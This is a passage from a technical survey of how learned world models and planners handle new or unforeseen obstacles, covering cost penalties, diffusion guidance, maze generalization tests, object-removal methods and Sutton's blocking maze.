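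The two methods could well rank differently for a new obstacle. Adversarial training always uses the recorded next state as the target, so it can't teach the model about a wall that isn't in the data. It might even blur the edges of walls that are in the data, since a small change in position can determine whether a step is blocked. Success on the Wall task still reached 96%, but very large changes to the encoded states reduced it. Online training would record that the new wall blocks a step, provided the simulator included that wall.

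Both sets of experiments show that a search over actions can be made less prone to exploitation. Neither included a state search for comparison. A fair test would use the same energy term, kind of noise, number of samples and new wall for both searches.

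## What can a planner do when it is told about the new obstacle?

A designer can make a planner account for a known obstacle without retraining the world model, by adding a term to the plan's score that penalizes routes through the obstacle. This helps a good deal but is not reliable. A simulated car hit far fewer potholes once its planner had a map of them, but a real robot arm still collided in 6 of 25 runs that its planner had checked beforehand.

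### Adding the obstacle to the score

Let $c(s)$ be a penalty that is positive where the state $s$ touches the obstacle and zero elsewhere, and let $\beta$ set its weight. In a state plan, the penalty is one more energy, as Du and colleagues note:

$$J(s_2, \dots, s_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} E_\theta(s_t, s_{t+1}) + \lVert s_T - g \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_{t=2}^{T} c(s_t).$$

An action plan contains no states, so the penalty applies to the states that the model predicts:

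$$J(a_1, \dots, a_H) = \lVert \hat{s}_{H+1} - g \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_{t=2}^{H+1} c(\hat{s}_t), \qquad \hat{s}_{t+1} = f(\hat{s}_t, a_t).$$

If the plan is a sequence of states, the penalty is computed on exactly the planned positions, but the agent may be unable to follow them. If the plan is a sequence of actions, the agent can execute every action, but the penalty is computed on predicted positions. If those predictions have drifted by 0.1 units, the positions used for the penalty are 0.1 units away from where the agent will be.

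MPPI, which averages candidate plans with more weight on the better ones, needs no other change. Suppose that a straight plan has an energy of 0.2 and a detour has an energy of 0.5. With a temperature of 1, their weights are

$$\frac{e^{-0.2}}{e^{-0.2} + e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.57 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{e^{-0.5}}{e^{-0.2} + e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.43.$$

If the straight plan crosses a new wall with a penalty of 5, its energy rises to 5.2. The straight plan then gets a weight of about 0.01 and the detour about 0.99, so the average is almost exactly the detour.

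The same penalty can be too small in a different search. At a temperature of 10, the candidate through the wall would have a weight of 0.38 and the one around it 0.62. Even at a temperature of 1, if 100 candidates go straight through the wall and only one goes around it, the 100 still have 48% of the weight. On the 2 by 2 map, where the wall ends 0.5 units above the centre, a detour at a height of 0.6 would then pull the average up to only 0.31, so the averaged path would still hit the wall.

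A hard constraint, equivalent to an infinite penalty, solves this case because it gives every plan that touches the wall a weight of zero. But if no candidate avoids the wall, all the weights are zero and the search has no usable plans to average. A finite penalty can still rank such plans, for example by how much of each lies inside the obstacle. *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* uses both, with a hard constraint that the plan must end in a set of goal positions and a finite cost for hazards along the way.

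### Averaging two good detours

A wall penalty does not solve the averaging problem described earlier, in which two mirror-image detours average to a straight line through the wall. Suppose one detour passes 0.6 units above the centre of the wall and the other passes 0.6 units below it. Each has an energy of 0.5 and gets half the weight, but their average has an energy of 5.2. The planner returns that average, the worst of the three plans, even though the penalty scores all three correctly.

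The average clears the end of the wall only if the better detour has about 92% of the weight. At a temperature of 1, this requires an energy advantage of $\ln 11 \approx 2.4$. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 reduces the required advantage to 0.24. Repeating the search can also help, since a chance imbalance in one batch may shift the next batch towards one side.

Du and colleagues' state planner averages its candidates in this way, so a wide variety of plans could hurt it as well as help it. A safer procedure is to check whether the average plan hits anything before executing it, and to use the best single candidate if it does.

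### Steering a diffusion planner

A diffusion planner, which turns random noise into a plan step by step, avoids the averaging problem because it develops each plan separately, so some plans can pass to the left of an obstacle and others to the right. In *Motion Planning Diffusion*, Carvalho, Le and colleagues (2023) use guidance to steer each unfinished plan towards a lower obstacle penalty.

At noise level $k$, the network supplies a Gaussian distribution for the slightly cleaner plan, with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$. Let $C(x)$ be the penalty summed over all the states in plan $x$. If $e^{-\beta C(x)}$ is the likelihood that the plan meets the new requirement, Bayes' rule multiplies the two. Treating $C$ as linear near $\mu_k$ makes the product another Gaussian, with the same covariance and the mean

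$$\mu_k - \beta\,\Sigma_k \nabla C(\mu_k).$$

The covariance shrinks to zero as the noise disappears, so this correction would fade just as the plan takes its final shape. Carvalho and colleagues therefore leave $\Sigma_k$ out of the correction and draw the next plan as

$$x_{k-1} = \mu_k - \beta \nabla C(\mu_k) + \sigma_k z,$$

where $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma_k$ its scale. They then reset the first and last states to the start and the goal, and repeat.

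Their penalty uses the signed distance $d$ from the robot to the nearest obstacle surface, which is negative inside the obstacle. The penalty is $\epsilon - d$ when $d \le \epsilon$ and zero otherwise, where $\epsilon$ is a safety margin. Reducing this penalty moves a state inside the obstacle out through the nearest surface, and moves a state outside it but within the margin further away.

Another approach gives the network a description of the obstacles as an input. *Accelerated Multi-Modal Motion Planning Using Context-Conditioned Diffusion Models* (2025) trains a planner this way, leaving out the description in some training examples so that the network learns to plan with and without it. At test time, the planner amplifies the difference between the two predictions. This method, called *classifier-free guidance*, removes the need to write a penalty, but the training data must show how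 paths respond to obstacles. Carvalho, Le and colleagues (2024) argue in *Motion Planning Diffusion*, an extended version of their method, that a penalty is more flexible because a designer can write one for a constraint that nobody knew about during training.

### What happened in tests with added obstacles?

The pothole test in *Deep Imitative Models* is an early example. The model learned to estimate how likely an expert driver would be to follow a given path, using 25 hours of simulated driving in one town. The planner looked for a four-second path that was likely under this model, led towards the destination and, in the test condition, avoided potholes marked on a map. A simple controller turned the path into steering, throttle and braking. Each condition had ten episodes in the training town and ten in a new one.

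| Town | Pothole penalty | Potholes hit | Episodes completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town | No | 177 of 230 | 100% |
| Training town | Yes | 10 of 230 | 90% |
| New town | No | 82 of 154 | 100% |
| New town | Yes | 35 of 154 | 70% |

The penalty cut the hit rate from 77% to 4% in the training town and from 53% to 23% in the new one. To avoid the potholes, the car drove closer to the centre line and sometimes crossed it, and its time in the wrong lane rose to 1.53% in both towns. The car completed one fewer episode out of ten in one town and three fewer in the other. These drops are too small to rule out chance, though driving in unfamiliar positions would be expected to cause more collisions. Because the potholes existed only in the cost map and never blocked the car, the test shows that the planner can avoid marked places, but not that it can find another way when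 its route is closed.

Carvalho and colleagues (2023) trained a separate diffusion model on collision-free paths in each of four environments, then added solid spheres and boxes to those environments for testing. The planner generated 100 plans for each of 100 pairs of start and goal. A pair counted as a success if at least one plan was free of collisions.

| Environment | Original: unguided | Original: guided | Extra obstacles: unguided | Extra obstacles: guided | Guided states in collision, extra obstacles |
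|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in 2D | 98% | 99% | 60% | 79% | 10.3% |
| Point in a 3D maze | 54% | 85% | 51% | 82% | 3.1% |
| Robot arm among spheres | 88% | 100% | 78% | 93% | 12.5% |
| Robot arm beside a shelf | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 4.1% |

Guidance helped in three environments but not beside the shelf, where the unguided planner already succeeded for every pair. That planner had no information about the extra obstacles, but at least one of its 100 varied plans happened to miss them. Du and colleagues claimed this benefit for diverse plans, but it depends on a collision checker that knows where the obstacles are and can pick out a plan that avoids them.

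The success measure is generous because it requires only one usable plan per batch. If each plan had an independent 5% chance of avoiding every obstacle, a batch of 100 would contain a usable plan 99.4% of the time. The share of states in collision is less favorable to the planner. Among the spheres, for example, that share rose from 1.2% to 12.5% when the extra obstacles appeared, while success fell only from 100% to 93%.

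Carvalho and colleagues had a real robot arm move a bottle around new obstacles. They generated 30 plans, discarded the five that hit something in their model of the scene, and ran the other 25. Nineteen avoided collisions. The team suspects that the other six failed because the planner's collision penalty treated the arm as a set of spheres, which only approximates its shape.

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Based Diffusion Motion Planning*, tested a planner on more obstacles than it saw in training. Their network takes the positions of a fixed number of blocks and has learned from solved problems which paths get around them. To handle extra blocks, they divide all the blocks into groups of that fixed size, run the network on each group, and add the resulting energies. For two robot arms side by side, the network trained on five blocks. With nine, adding the energies gave a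 success rate of 87.8%, compared with 58.1% when the network received all nine at once. For a point in a 2D map, with six blocks in training and nine in the test, the gain was smaller, from 95.4% to 99.5%.

Adding the energies is only approximately correct. For two groups of obstacles $C_1$ and $C_2$ that constrain the plan $x$ independently, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid C_1, C_2) \propto \frac{p(x \mid C_1)\; p(x \mid C_2)}{p(x)}.$$

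Summing the two energies gives the numerator but omits the division by $p(x)$, so it counts the general preference for ordinary-looking paths twice. Luo and colleagues note that the sum is exact if all paths are equally likely beforehand. The blocks had a familiar size and shape, so the test covered new numbers and arrangements of blocks but not a new kind of object.

### Local minima

With a penalty, the planner can identify bad plans, but a search that makes small changes to a plan may not find a good one. In the running example, a state on the straight route just left of the wall has the wall's surface directly to its right, so the gradient of a distance penalty pushes it further left. The gradient pushes the next state, on the other side of the wall, further right, so neither state moves up towards the end of the wall.

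With a margin of 0.05, two states that begin at −0.025 and 0.025 would move to −0.05 and 0.05. The penalty would be zero, but the plan would still cross the wall, in a single step twice as long as the point can take. Carvalho and colleagues mention speeding up through obstacles as a typical local minimum of methods that optimise a whole path. The transition energy should discourage such a step, but it would pull the states back towards the wall rather than around it.

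Concave obstacles, which are hollow or hooked, are harder still because a path can get caught inside them. Luo and colleagues tested planners on maps with six convex blocks and maps with seven concave ones. The success rate of a traditional method that follows the gradient of hand-written potentials fell from 64.9% on the convex maps to 28.0% on the concave maps, and that of Carvalho and colleagues' guided planner fell from 77.9% to 44.4%. Luo and colleagues' own planner solved every problem in both sets, but it was trained on maps with the same kinds of obstacle.

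Better predictions don't remove the problem if the goal term causes it. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a point that moves along the curve $(s, s^2)$ towards a goal at $s = 2$. Each action raises $s$ by at most 1/8, and the planner looks five actions ahead with exact predictions and a perfect search. From $s = -1.5$, the squared distance to the goal is about 15.3, and every other position it can reach in five actions is farther away, so the best plan is always to stay still. The planner would have to look 17 actions ahead to find a position closer to the goal. Adding an obstacle penalty would not change the outcome.

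Liu and colleagues have the planner aim at a nearby point on a recorded route instead of the final goal. Across four tasks, this raised the average success rate of a CEM search from 9.2% to 59.8% with the same world model. However, they added no obstacles. If the recorded routes ran straight across the empty map, the next target might lie directly behind a new wall. An older method uses a global search to find a rough collision-free route and then smooths it, but this requires a map that already includes the wall.

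### Leaving the training data

The penalty can also conflict with what the model has learned. In the earlier example, where 90% of recorded steps went right and 10% went up, the climb to the end of the wall added 22 to the energy of a state plan. With a wall penalty of 5, the route through the wall would still have lower energy than the detour. Raising the penalty to 50 might produce the detour, but through transitions that are rare or absent in the training data. An action planner runs a similar risk of model exploitation if the detour passes through states where the model's predictions are poor.

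Carvalho and colleagues manage this conflict with two settings in their 2024 version. One limits how far guidance can move a plan from the network's proposal at each step, since a large shift would give the network an input unlike its training data. The other reduces the network's influence, because its usual plans might all miss the space that the new obstacle leaves free. The first setting keeps the plan near the network's proposals while the second lets it move away, and the right balance depends on how far the detour lies from the recorded paths.

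### Between the planned states

A plan with no penalty can still hit the obstacle between planned states, because the penalty applies only at those states. If the agent travels at most a distance $L$ between one planned state and the next, every point on its path is within $L/2$ of one of them. The agent therefore cannot touch the obstacle if both states are more than $L/2$ away from it.

For the point on the 2 by 2 map, $L$ is 0.05, so a margin of just over 0.025 is enough. A planner with 25 steps between planned states would need a margin of 0.625, which would rule out many usable routes around the wall. Both the margin and the step length must be hard constraints, because with a penalty the planner could violate either one to get a better score. The rule also assumes that the agent reaches the planned states. Carvalho and colleagues' later version represents each plan as a smooth curve,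 which makes it easy to check many more points along it, though not every point.

### What does success credit?

A designer who writes the penalty supplies both the obstacle's location and its effect. The learned model contributes only feasible motion or, in the diffusion planners, plausible paths. It is therefore useful to compare these planners with a conventional one given the same map. In the 2023 tests, RRTConnect, which builds a path by random search and learns nothing from data, succeeded for 99% or 100% of the pairs in every environment with extra obstacles. The guided planner never did better and was 21 percentage points worse in 2D. However, it was faster at producing many plans, taking 1.1 seconds instead of about 90 to produce 100 plans for the arm among spheres.

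Luo and colleagues' planner does more of the obstacle avoidance itself, because it learned from examples how paths bend around blocks. But it also generates 20 candidate plans and uses a collision checker to choose one. For the robot arms, it then repairs plans that fail the check. In a test with the same number of blocks as in training, allowing up to ten repair attempts raised success for the two arms from 47.0% to 80.8%, so much of the final success rate can come from the checker.

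These experiments provide little evidence about whether leaving actions out of the plan helps. The planners in the pothole test and in both sets of diffusion experiments all searched over states or paths, and none of the experiments compared them with an action planner that used the same penalty.

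## Do world models handle new walls and objects that they can see?

World models trained on several wall layouts can often plan through new arrangements of the same kind of wall, without an added penalty for touching one. They do much worse with unfamiliar objects, which can distort a model's predictions or disappear from them. Although both kinds of obstacle appear in the input, the planner can avoid one only if the model predicts how it affects movement.

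### New mazes built from familiar walls

Sobal and colleagues compared their planner, PLDM (planning with a latent dynamics model), against five methods that train a policy directly. PLDM uses MPPI to find actions that bring the predicted latent states close to the latent state of a goal image.

Training minimises the gap between predicted and encoded latent states. An encoder that gave every image the same latent state would make this gap zero, so Sobal and colleagues add loss terms that force the latent states to vary. Another term trains the model so that the action can be predicted from the latent states before and after it. None of the terms refers to walls, but the encoder has to preserve information about walls because the predictor's error would otherwise be large whenever a wall stops the agent.

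Each maze is a 4 by 4 grid whose cells are either wall or open space. Between 50% and 75% of the cells are open, and all the open cells connect. The agent is a point with momentum, and each action sets its acceleration. The input is a top-down picture of the maze plus the agent's velocity. The training data came from random actions at random starting places, which would have included many collisions with walls.

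Sobal and colleagues divided one million transitions among 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts, so the variety of the data changed but the amount did not. They tested every method on 40 layouts absent from training, with one start and goal in each, at least three cells apart. For the systems trained on five layouts, they also measured how far each test layout $L$ was from the nearest training layout $L_i$:

$$D_{\min} = \min_i d(L, L_i),$$

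where the edit distance $d$ is the number of cells that differ. A maze that closes one cell of its nearest training maze and opens another has a distance of 2. Each distance had five layouts with five trials apiece, and all the results are averages over three training seeds.

The five competing methods are model-free, meaning they learn to act without a model that predicts the next state. GCBC copies recorded actions that led towards a goal. CRL, GCIQL and HIQL learn how reachable a goal is from each state and derive their policies from that. HILP learns a latent space where the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, and a policy that can move in any chosen direction through that space.

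On a single fixed maze, all six methods succeeded in 97% to 100% of episodes. On new mazes, PLDM did best, even after training on only five layouts, while the other methods failed. The other methods' success fell as the test layouts differed more from the training ones, but PLDM's did not fall as theirs did. Sobal and colleagues report these success rates only in graphs. A success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 points with 40 trials and about 20 points with 25. The tests can therefore establish a large gap between PLDM and the other methods, but they could miss a modest decline in PLDM's success.

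The new mazes also probably consist mostly of corners and corridors that occurred in training. A 4 by 4 grid contains nine overlapping 2 by 2 blocks of cells, so five training mazes contain 45 such blocks, and each block has only 16 possible patterns.

PLDM's network is well suited to this kind of novelty because it is convolutional. It applies the same small calculation at every position in the image, so what it learns about a wall in one corner carries over to a wall in another. The layer sizes imply that each part of a one-step prediction depends mainly on a patch about 29 pixels wide of the 64-pixel-wide image. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of this network from the benefit of planning.

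Edit distance is also a poor guide to difficulty. Closing any single cell has an edit distance of 1, but closing the last cell of a dead end leaves the routes between all other cells unchanged, while closing one in a busy corridor can send the agent around the whole maze.

### Why did the policies fail in new mazes?

A likely reason is that a new wall changes the results of few single steps but changes many distances. In the running example, the wall makes a perfect model of the empty map wrong on only about 2.5% of the map, yet it lengthens the shortest route between any two points whose connecting line crosses it. A method that has learned distances or actions for particular layouts must correct many of them when the walls move. PLDM only has to predict the next few effects of each action, and the search works out a new route each time.

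That search is slow. In a simpler task with two rooms, PLDM took 13.4 seconds to run a 200-step episode, compared with 0.12 seconds for GCIQL.

Planning was less effective when the training data lacked a type of movement that the route required. In the two-room task, a wall with one door stays in the same place throughout training and testing, and the agent must reach a goal in the other room. About 35% of the ordinary training trajectories pass through the door. Sobal and colleagues also trained every method on a dataset of the same size, three million transitions, in which no trajectory did. The success rates were:

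| Method | Ordinary data | No door crossings |
|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |

HILP, which failed in the new mazes, performed perfectly here. Sobal and colleagues suggest that its latent space makes it easy to join trajectories from the two rooms. PLDM had to predict a passage through the door with no recorded example of one. It still did better than the other four methods, although it had been the worst of the six with ordinary data.

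This test doesn't contradict the maze results, because no wall moved. But it shows that a visible opening can be as much of a problem as a visible wall. If a new layout has a kind of gap that nothing passed through in the training data, the model may not predict that the agent can use it. The random mazes largely avoided this problem because their training data covered both walls and passages.

### Moved walls in DINO-WM and its successors

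*DINO-WM* encodes images with DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large collection of images, and does not train it further on the task. DINOv2 returns a separate list of numbers for each patch of the image, so the latent state preserves where things are. A transformer then predicts the patches at the next step from recent patches and actions.

*DINO-WM* reports higher success than earlier world models when layouts or objects vary, including in its WallRandom test, which varies the walls and doors. A version that encodes the whole image as one summary vector, instead of as separate patches, succeeded in 64% of WallRandom episodes. The summary vector must therefore preserve a fair amount of information about the wall and door, although knowing the door's exact location would help a planner steer through a narrow one.

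*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) later used larger mazes, training PLDM on 25 mazes with a 10 by 10 grid and testing it on 20 others. It compared the ordinary planner with a two-level planner, which runs MPPI at two time scales so that the coarse search can look further ahead than the fine one. Both did better than GCIQL, HIQL and HILP on the new mazes. The two-level planner's lead over the ordinary one grew as the distance between start and goal increased from 5–8 cells to 13–16.

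This pattern suggests that the ordinary planner had trouble with long routes partly because of its search, so better recognition of walls would not fix every failure in these mazes.

The planner's score can cause the same trouble if it ignores the wall, as straight-line distance does. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) addresses this with a learned adapter that changes how the planner scores latent states. The adapter was trained on one layout of DotWall, a task where a ball must go through a doorway in a wall, and then tested without further training on four others. In each, the wall had moved by 6 units and the doorway by 8.

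The test compared the cost at 688 ball positions with the length of the shortest legal route to the goal. In all 16 unseen cases, the adapted cost ordered more pairs of positions correctly than the raw latent distance did. Learned distances can therefore adjust to a moved wall to some extent, at least when the move is small and the wall is visible.

However, the test measured rankings, not whether a planner reached the goal. A few mistakes near the doorway could still trap a planner if the cost rose with each step towards the opening, even though each step shortened the remaining route. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* therefore counts such steps separately.

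### Does it help to describe walls relative to the agent?

When the input is an image, the network must work out how far the agent is from the wall. *Before We Adapt* (Mesbah and Wu, 2026) tested input that gives these distances directly. In its grid world, FourRooms, the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward one cell. If the agent tries to move into a blocked cell, it stays where it is.

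Mesbah and Wu trained two systems in one room for 100,000 steps, with six random seeds, and tested their predictions in three other rooms without further training. One was Dyna-Q, which uses a learned model to generate extra practice for its action values. The other was TD-MPC, which plans with a model in a learned latent space. Each system had three versions with different inputs:

- the agent's global position and direction
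- its direction and its distance from the nearest obstacle ahead, behind, left and right
- all of this information together

The measure was the logarithm of the one-step prediction error relative to the average error in the training room:

$$G = \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{E_{\text{new}}}{\overline{E}_{\text{train}}}\right).$$

A value of 1 means the error is ten times as large. With global positions as input, the error rose in the unseen rooms, most where both coordinates lay outside the training range. With distances, it was much more stable, and with both kinds of input, it was in between.

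Relative inputs help because they let one rule cover every room. Suppose the right-hand wall of the training room begins at column 13. A network that receives global positions can fit the data by learning that a step to the right from column 12 fails, but that rule doesn't apply to a step from column 25 in a room whose wall begins at column 26. If the network receives distances instead, it can learn that a forward step fails when there is no free cell ahead, which is true beside both walls.

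Global positions in a distant room are also unlike any in the training data. Mesbah and Wu scale 156 columns to the range from −1 to 1, so a room 13 cells wide covers a twelfth of it. In one controlled test, they moved the training room sideways by 26 or 39 columns, which is two or three room widths, and changed nothing else. The error with global positions rose. The move did not change the distances, so a model that uses only distances was bound to pass this test. Mesbah and Wu therefore call the distance input an optimistic reference.

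The results in the other three rooms are more informative because the layouts differed too. Mesbah and Wu also changed the layout without moving the room. A global position doesn't show where a new obstacle is, so errors near the obstacle were unavoidable, as they would be for Du and colleagues' particle.

Distances also have drawbacks. When the agent steps past the end of an obstacle on its left, the distance on that side suddenly increases, and the previous four distances may not indicate that this is about to happen. The resulting prediction errors can also occur in the training room, which would raise the baseline in the formula for $G$ and make the distance input appear more stable than it is.

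Distances alone also aren't enough to plan a long route. Two corners with the same surroundings produce the same input, so an agent in one of them can't tell which direction leads to the goal. Adding the global position solves this but brings back some of the prediction error. It might work better to predict movement from local distances and score progress using a separate estimate of position. Mesbah and Wu measured only one-step error, so their study doesn't show whether any of these inputs leads to better plans.

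To check whether TD-MPC's latent states had become less dependent on the room, they also trained simple linear models to recover the agent's direction and local position from latent states in the training room, then applied them unchanged in other rooms. The linear models did not always work there, and they failed worst on global positions in a shifted room. Learning a latent space does not by itself produce a relative description. PLDM's convolutional network has part of this property built in, which may be one reason it coped with new mazes.

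### Do changes in appearance tell us about obstacles?

Maes and colleagues tested world models on Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. They had trained three models on expert recordings with the standard appearance, then changed one feature of the scene at a time. LeWM is LeWorldModel, the image-based model that Singh reproduced. The success rates were:

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
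|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Agent colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Background colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Agent size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Block size | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Agent shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Block shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |

The first row seems to conflict with the platform's main comparison, where the same three models scored 94%, 78% and 92%. The tests differ in the source of their problems. In both, the start and goal are 25 steps apart in a recorded trajectory, and the planner has 50 steps to reach the goal. The main comparison used expert trajectories, like those in the training data. The tests in the table used trajectories from a random policy, which lead to different arrangements of agent and block.

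This change of trajectories alone lowered DINO-WM's score by 72 points, with no change in colour. Comparing LeWM's 94% with its 12% for a recoloured agent would therefore exaggerate the effect of colour. The change of trajectories accounts for 43.2 points of that 82-point drop, and the new colour for the other 38.8.

DINO-WM's small losses in the table are not good evidence of robustness, because it scored only 20% before the changes and could not fall much further. If each altered condition used 50 episodes, as the main comparison did, a score of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Most of the drops for LeWM and PLDM are too large to be chance, but PLDM scored about the same as before when the agent's shape changed.

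None of these changes adds an obstacle. A new colour doesn't change the physics, so the model should predict the same movement. A new size or shape can change how the agent and block touch. A new wall requires the prediction to change, so a model could pass every colour test and still predict that the agent will go through a wall.

The colour results matter for walls in a more limited way. LeWM's success stayed high on white and green backgrounds but collapsed on strong red, blue and purple ones, and Maes and colleagues suggest that it depends on particular colour contrasts. A model trained to predict collisions with walls of one colour might therefore fail at a wall of another colour, even in a familiar position. The maze tests above varied wall positions but did not cover this possibility.

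Maes and colleagues also placed solid squares over parts of the image as distractors. The models handled a few squares, but success fell rapidly as more were added. The squares blocked nothing in the simulator, so they should not affect a good model's predictions. However, a test that rewards models for being unaffected by unfamiliar shapes could favour one whose predictions also fail to account for unfamiliar obstacles. A fair test would include both kinds of object and check that the predictions change only for those that block movement.

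Prediction error was a poor guide to which plans would fail. Maes and colleagues ran 256 trajectories in each of four settings, ranging from expert training data to random trajectories with every feature of the scene altered. For both LeWM and PLDM, average error rose as the settings became less familiar, but within each setting the errors of successful and failed plans overlapped heavily.

Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the prediction error, cause the failures. Their evidence doesn't cleanly separate the two, because they average the error over a whole trajectory. As in Wang and colleagues' grid world, the average could hide the errors that matter, such as a small mistake when the agent touches the block.

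### What happens when an object is entirely unfamiliar?

An unfamiliar object can damage more than the prediction of the object itself. In *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained DINO-WM on 500 trajectories of a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, tasked with moving a green pepper from a cutting board to a pan. They then added objects absent from its training data, including a cardboard box, a kettle and a pressure cooker.

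A separate policy proposed several action plans, the world model predicted images of their outcomes, and a vision-language model chose among them. In the predictions, the new objects became distorted or disappeared. In one case, the cooker disappeared, so the vision-language model approved a plan that would have hit it. In others, the target pepper disappeared, or the prediction showed a grasp succeeding when it would have failed in reality.

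Chen and colleagues' remedy, ReOI, first has the world model predict the outcome of a familiar action sequence. A vision-language model then looks for objects that have disappeared or changed unnaturally by the fifth frame. Other networks cut these objects out of the original image and fill in the background. The world model predicts again from the cleaned image, which is closer to its training data. ReOI then pastes the objects back into every predicted frame, using estimated depth to determine which surfaces are in front. If the arm appears to pass through one of the objects, the vision-language model should reject the plan.

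In ten trials per method, ReOI raised the success rate from 20% with plain DINO-WM to 70% and reduced the collision rate from 40% to 10%. Another method, which rejects any prediction too far from the training data, also collided in 10% of trials but never completed the task. With so few trials, these results are only suggestive. Fisher's exact test gives a $p$-value of about 0.07 for ReOI's gain in success and 0.30 for its drop in collisions.

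The image comparisons support the explanation that the new objects had disturbed other parts of the prediction. Chen and colleagues found that structural similarity between predicted and real images, where 1 is a perfect match, rose from 0.51 to 0.94 for the whole scene, but much of this gain could come from pasting the objects back. When they removed the new objects from both sets of images before comparing them, similarity still rose from 0.63 to 0.79, so the predictions of the arm and the familiar objects had improved too.

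### When is it wrong to remove an object from the input?

Removing an object is safe for planning only if the object doesn't affect the outcome or another part of the system accounts for its effect. If we erase the wall from an image of the 2 by 2 map, the image becomes more familiar to the model, which will accurately predict movement over an empty map. But the wall is still in the real environment, so the planner will send the point into it.

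ReOI avoids this by putting the object back before it checks the plan. The vision-language model then finds the collision in the edited images, much as a collision checker would if it were given the obstacle. The world model still doesn't predict the collision, so the robot's improved success is evidence that the combined system works, but doesn't show that DINO-WM had learned how the new objects affect movement.

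The check can also miss a collision. Chen and colleagues give the vision-language model four frames from each predicted plan, so an arm could pass through a thin object between two frames. Errors in the estimated depth could make the arm appear to be in front of an object that it would hit. ReOI can also remove and replace only the objects it identifies, so it may leave a troublesome one in the world model's input.

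ReOI selects from plans proposed by a policy that learned from 120 demonstrations. If all of those plans go through the new object, the system can reject them and ask a person for help, but even a perfect check can't give it a path around the object. A planner that searched for new actions using the cleaned image would still need to account for the object's position when scoring them.

Pasting an object back in its original place also assumes that it doesn't move. Rejecting every plan that involves contact is sensible for a fixed wall or a hot pan that the robot must never touch. But if a light cardboard box blocks the only route, the right plan may be to push it aside. ReOI would show the arm passing through a stationary box and reject that plan, because the edited prediction doesn't show how the box would move when pushed.

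## What happens when the planner learns of the obstacle only by hitting it?

An agent that hits a wall it could not foresee gets past it only after a change in its position, its model or the plans it tries. The oldest test of this, Richard Sutton's blocking maze from 1990, closes a route that the agent has already learned. Most later tests of deep world models changed a reward instead of a route. Two robot systems from 2026 retrain a world model at test time, but neither was tested with an added obstacle.

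### The blocking maze

Sutton designed the maze for Dyna, an agent that learns from real moves and also practises on a learned model between them. Sutton and Barto also describe the experiment in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. A barrier with a gap at its right-hand end separates the start from the goal in a small grid. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time it reaches the goal and nothing otherwise. After 1,000 steps the gap closes and another opens at the left-hand end, which makes the route longer.

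The score is the cumulative reward, plotted against the number of steps. Waiting near the goal earns nothing. The curve climbs steadily while the agent uses the short route, then goes flat when the gap closes, because the agent wanders behind the barrier without reaching the goal. It climbs again, less steeply, once the agent finds the new gap. The length of the flat stretch shows how long the agent took to find another route.

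The basic version, Dyna-Q, uses a table as its model, recording the latest result of every move the agent has tried. One bump against the closed gap corrects the entry for that move. The new gap, at the left-hand end, is harder to find, because the table either records that the move through it failed or has no entry for that move. Planning with this table therefore gives the agent no reason to go there.

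Dyna-Q+ adds an exploration bonus. If the agent last tried a move $\tau$ steps ago, planning treats its reward $r$ as

$$r + \kappa\sqrt{\tau},$$

where $\kappa$ is a small constant. The bonus is $30\kappa$ after 900 steps and $60\kappa$ after 3,600, so an old dead end eventually becomes worth checking again. The price is that the agent also keeps checking dead ends in a maze that never changes.

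Dyna-Q+ collected more reward than Dyna-Q, but it was already ahead before the route was blocked. Its final lead therefore overstates how much its exploration bonus helped it cope with the obstacle.

### Replanning, updating and varying the plan

Let $P(s; f)$ be the action that a deterministic planner chooses in state $s$ with model $f$. If a wall blocks that action, the next state is still $s$, so replanning with $f$ returns the same action.

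On the 2 by 2 map, 15 steps take the point from (−0.8, 0) to (−0.05, 0). The next step would end on the wall, so the point stays where it is. The planner observes (−0.05, 0), predicts that a step of (0.05, 0) will succeed, and issues it again. This repeats until the episode ends, so 985 moves would fail in an episode of 1,000 steps.

Replanning can help if the contact moves the agent. Suppose the point slides along the wall instead of stopping, and the goal is at (0.8, 0.7). Each new plan aims up and to the right, so the point slides up until it clears the top of the wall at y = 0.5. If the goal is at (0.8, 0.3), the point slides up to y = 0.3 and stays there.

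The agent can also update its model from the failed moves. Suppose each failure marks the wall as solid for 0.05 units on either side of the contact, and the planner looks far enough ahead to find the shortest route that still seems open. It tries to cross at heights of 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on, and gets past the end of the wall after ten failures. If each failure marked only 0.01 units on either side, the agent would need 50 failures. If each marked 0.6 units, it would need only one, but the planner would also miss any door in that stretch. The penalty that Vemula and colleagues attach to failed moves has the same effect without changing the model.

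A neural network is harder to correct than a table or a list of penalties. If 100,000 random training moves cover the map evenly, about 530 of them pass through the place where the wall now stands. If ten failed moves were added to that data, those 530 would outnumber them by about 50 to 1.

The agent can try varied plans without learning, but it has to stick to a plan for long enough. If the planner replans after every step and sends the point up or down the wall with equal probability, the point takes 100 steps on average to reach either end, compared with ten if it keeps to one direction. Without an update, the agent will also have to repeat the search in the next episode.

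### Can a deep world model absorb a local change?

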